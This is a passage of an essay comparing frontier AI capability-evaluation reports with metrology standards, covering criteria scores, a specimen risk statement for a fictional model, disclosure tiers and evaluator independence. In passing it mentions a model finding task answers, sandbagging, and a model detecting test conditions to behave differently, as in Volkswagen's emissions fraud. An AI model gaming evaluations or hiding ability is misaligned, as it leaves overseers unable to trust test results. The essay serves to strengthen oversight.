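Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote the reports. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed. For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion independently, and the companies could respond before the scores became final.

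| Report | Criteria at least partly met, for the best-documented test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three companies used some version of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Unlike the other two, Google DeepMind left out the human experts' scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's six chemical and biological results, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken the harder form of the test.

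For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three companies' reports met the criterion in part, and for 8, at least one met it in full. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. But no company stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, gave full details of elicitation, or showed an example question.

Intervals are also rare in other kinds of AI evaluation. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined studies of AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reported sets of results were point estimates with no measure of variability. This count doesn't show how often system cards from late 2026 include intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined.

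### A specimen statement

The statement below is about a fictional model, Larkspur 2. It uses the figures from the worked budget, in which the measured 50% time horizon was 12 hours and the threshold was 16 hours. The other details are invented.

| Part | Entry | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Item | Larkspur 2, weights frozen on October 1, 2026; safeguards off |
| | Measurand | Length of software or security task that the model, working alone, completes half the time; measured in the working time of a professional new to the project |
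| | Threshold | 16 hours, as an estimate of the ability to break into a defended company network; 95% range 8 to 32 hours |
| Observed | Method | 228 tasks, six attempts each; one scaffold, chosen on separate tasks; 50 million tokens per attempt |
| | Result | 12 hours; 95% interval 6 to 24 hours, for the choice of tasks only |
| | Irregularities | The evaluators rejected 11 successes because the model had found the answers |
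| Inferred | Corrections | × 0.81 for the curve, × 0.63 for noise in human times, × 1.73 for weak elicitation (a judgment) |
| | Best estimate | 10.6 hours; 95% interval 3.6 to 31 hours |
| | Probability above threshold | 27%; between 8% and 53% if one assumption changes |
| | Left out | Human attempts that failed (including them could raise the probability to 44%); sandbagging |
| | Traceability | To the working times of paid professionals; no reference model available |
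| Decided | Rule | Stronger safeguards if the probability exceeds 5%; published July 1, before testing |
| | Decision | The developer will add the safeguards |
| | Valid until | April 1, 2027, or until further training or a large advance in elicitation |
| | Signatures | Outside evaluator for observations and inferences; developer's board for the decision |

The statement lists the decision rule separately, so someone who accepts the 27% but would act only above 50% can reject the decision without disputing the evidence. The statement does not account for sandbagging, but allowing for hidden ability would only strengthen the case for safeguards.

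Full disclosure could help attackers, so some details have to stay private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes three tiers for biological results. Developers would publish benchmark scores, main findings and limitations, share full threat models and detailed analysis within trusted networks, and keep specific vulnerabilities private. The tier of some items, including the main findings, may depend on the results. A reader who sees no alarming result then can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out of the public tier. Under STREAM's partial remedy, the developer gives the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report.

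### Why people trust a certificate

The owner of the one-kilogram weight can't check the laboratory's 0.92 milligrams. According to UKAS, auditors sometimes ask laboratories to list their reference standards on the certificate. UKAS considers this unnecessary, because such a list does not show that the staff are well trained, the procedures valid or the room suitable. Its assessors visit the laboratory to confirm these things. Accredited laboratories also have to take part in comparisons with other laboratories, which can reveal errors they have missed. Other countries accept the certificates under agreements between accreditation bodies, provided the laboratory evaluates uncertainty by the GUM or an equivalent guide.

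Under NIST's policy, the user of a result has to assess whether a claim of traceability is valid. Few customers could do this alone, and this system relieves them of the task. For AI models, the user may be a legislator or a hospital with no means of repeating the test.

AI has some outside evaluators but no comparable system of inspection. SecureBio says it follows principles that extend AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and it has published some assessments independently of the developers. These commitments are useful, but an accredited laboratory also has an outside assessor who checks that it keeps them. Other evaluators review developers' documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card's transparency with that of earlier cards and of cards from OpenAI and Google. Reviewers can see that an interval is missing, but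 they would need another measurement to show that one is too narrow.

NIST may eventually provide some of those measurements through its program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS reports that the program will start with models that process both images and text, so it won't soon produce values for dangerous capabilities.

The closest thing to a comparison between laboratories is the joint testing by the international network of government institutes, which began in November 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These exercises have focused on how to run such tests, so they are weak evidence of how much the institutes' results differ. The virology scores for o3 and o1 give a rough idea of how much results can differ when testers don't coordinate. SecureBio's scores were 15 points below OpenAI's for o3 and 24 points below for o1. The answer format probably accounts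 for much of this gap, and OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

In a metrological comparison, the institutes would agree on a written definition of one measurand, and each would submit a value with a 95% interval before seeing the others' results. If all ten members took part, they could estimate the typical spread between laboratories to within about 24%, compared with about 50% for three teams, assuming the results are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. Every member could then use that estimate in later reports instead of guessing the dark uncertainty. Some institutes would have to publish results far from the rest, which may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

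### Who gains from a wide distribution

A developer can use a wide distribution to argue that the evidence is too weak to justify safeguards, or that the danger is too uncertain to go without them. The decision rule determines which argument works. For the invented threshold of 16 hours, doubling the reported uncertainty lowers the limit from 8.9 hours to 5.0 under a rule that triggers safeguards at a 5% probability. At the current rate of progress, that triggers them about three months sooner. Under a rule that waits for a 95% probability, the same doubling raises the limit from 28.6 hours to 51 and triggers safeguards about three months later.

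Under the 95% rule, a company that wants to avoid safeguards therefore has a reason to overstate its uncertainty, so a regulator would need to set a maximum for that uncertainty instead of a minimum. Caution can also serve a company's interests, since it may still use a powerful model for its own research while withholding it from the public.

A developer that fixes the rule before the test can't choose the more convenient argument afterwards. STREAM asks developers to say what would falsify their conclusions and whether they registered this in advance. A company can still change its rules or thresholds between models, as Anthropic has done with two of its thresholds. A developer that does so could report the verdict under both the old and new wordings for one generation of models, so that readers can tell a change in the model from a change in the wording.

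The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess models from those who develop them. This makes it harder for a team to assess its own work, though both groups still belong to a company with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, the family of models being assessed. Such a review may find mistakes, but it is not independent confirmation.

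Outside evaluators are more independent, but they usually depend on the developer for access. METR worked on Mythos 5.2 without payment, which removes one source of pressure. It had access through the API that customers use, along with some information from Anthropic. Its later assessment drew on much more internal information. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can judge how much weight to give the summary. A stronger arrangement would let the evaluator publish its estimate without the developer's consent, after an outside body had checked the text for dangerous details.

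Even an honest laboratory can certify a false result if the item behaves differently during the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning for AI companies. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected test conditions and reduced emissions until the test was over. Researchers caught the fraud by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators of AI models would similarly need evidence from ordinary use to check their test results.
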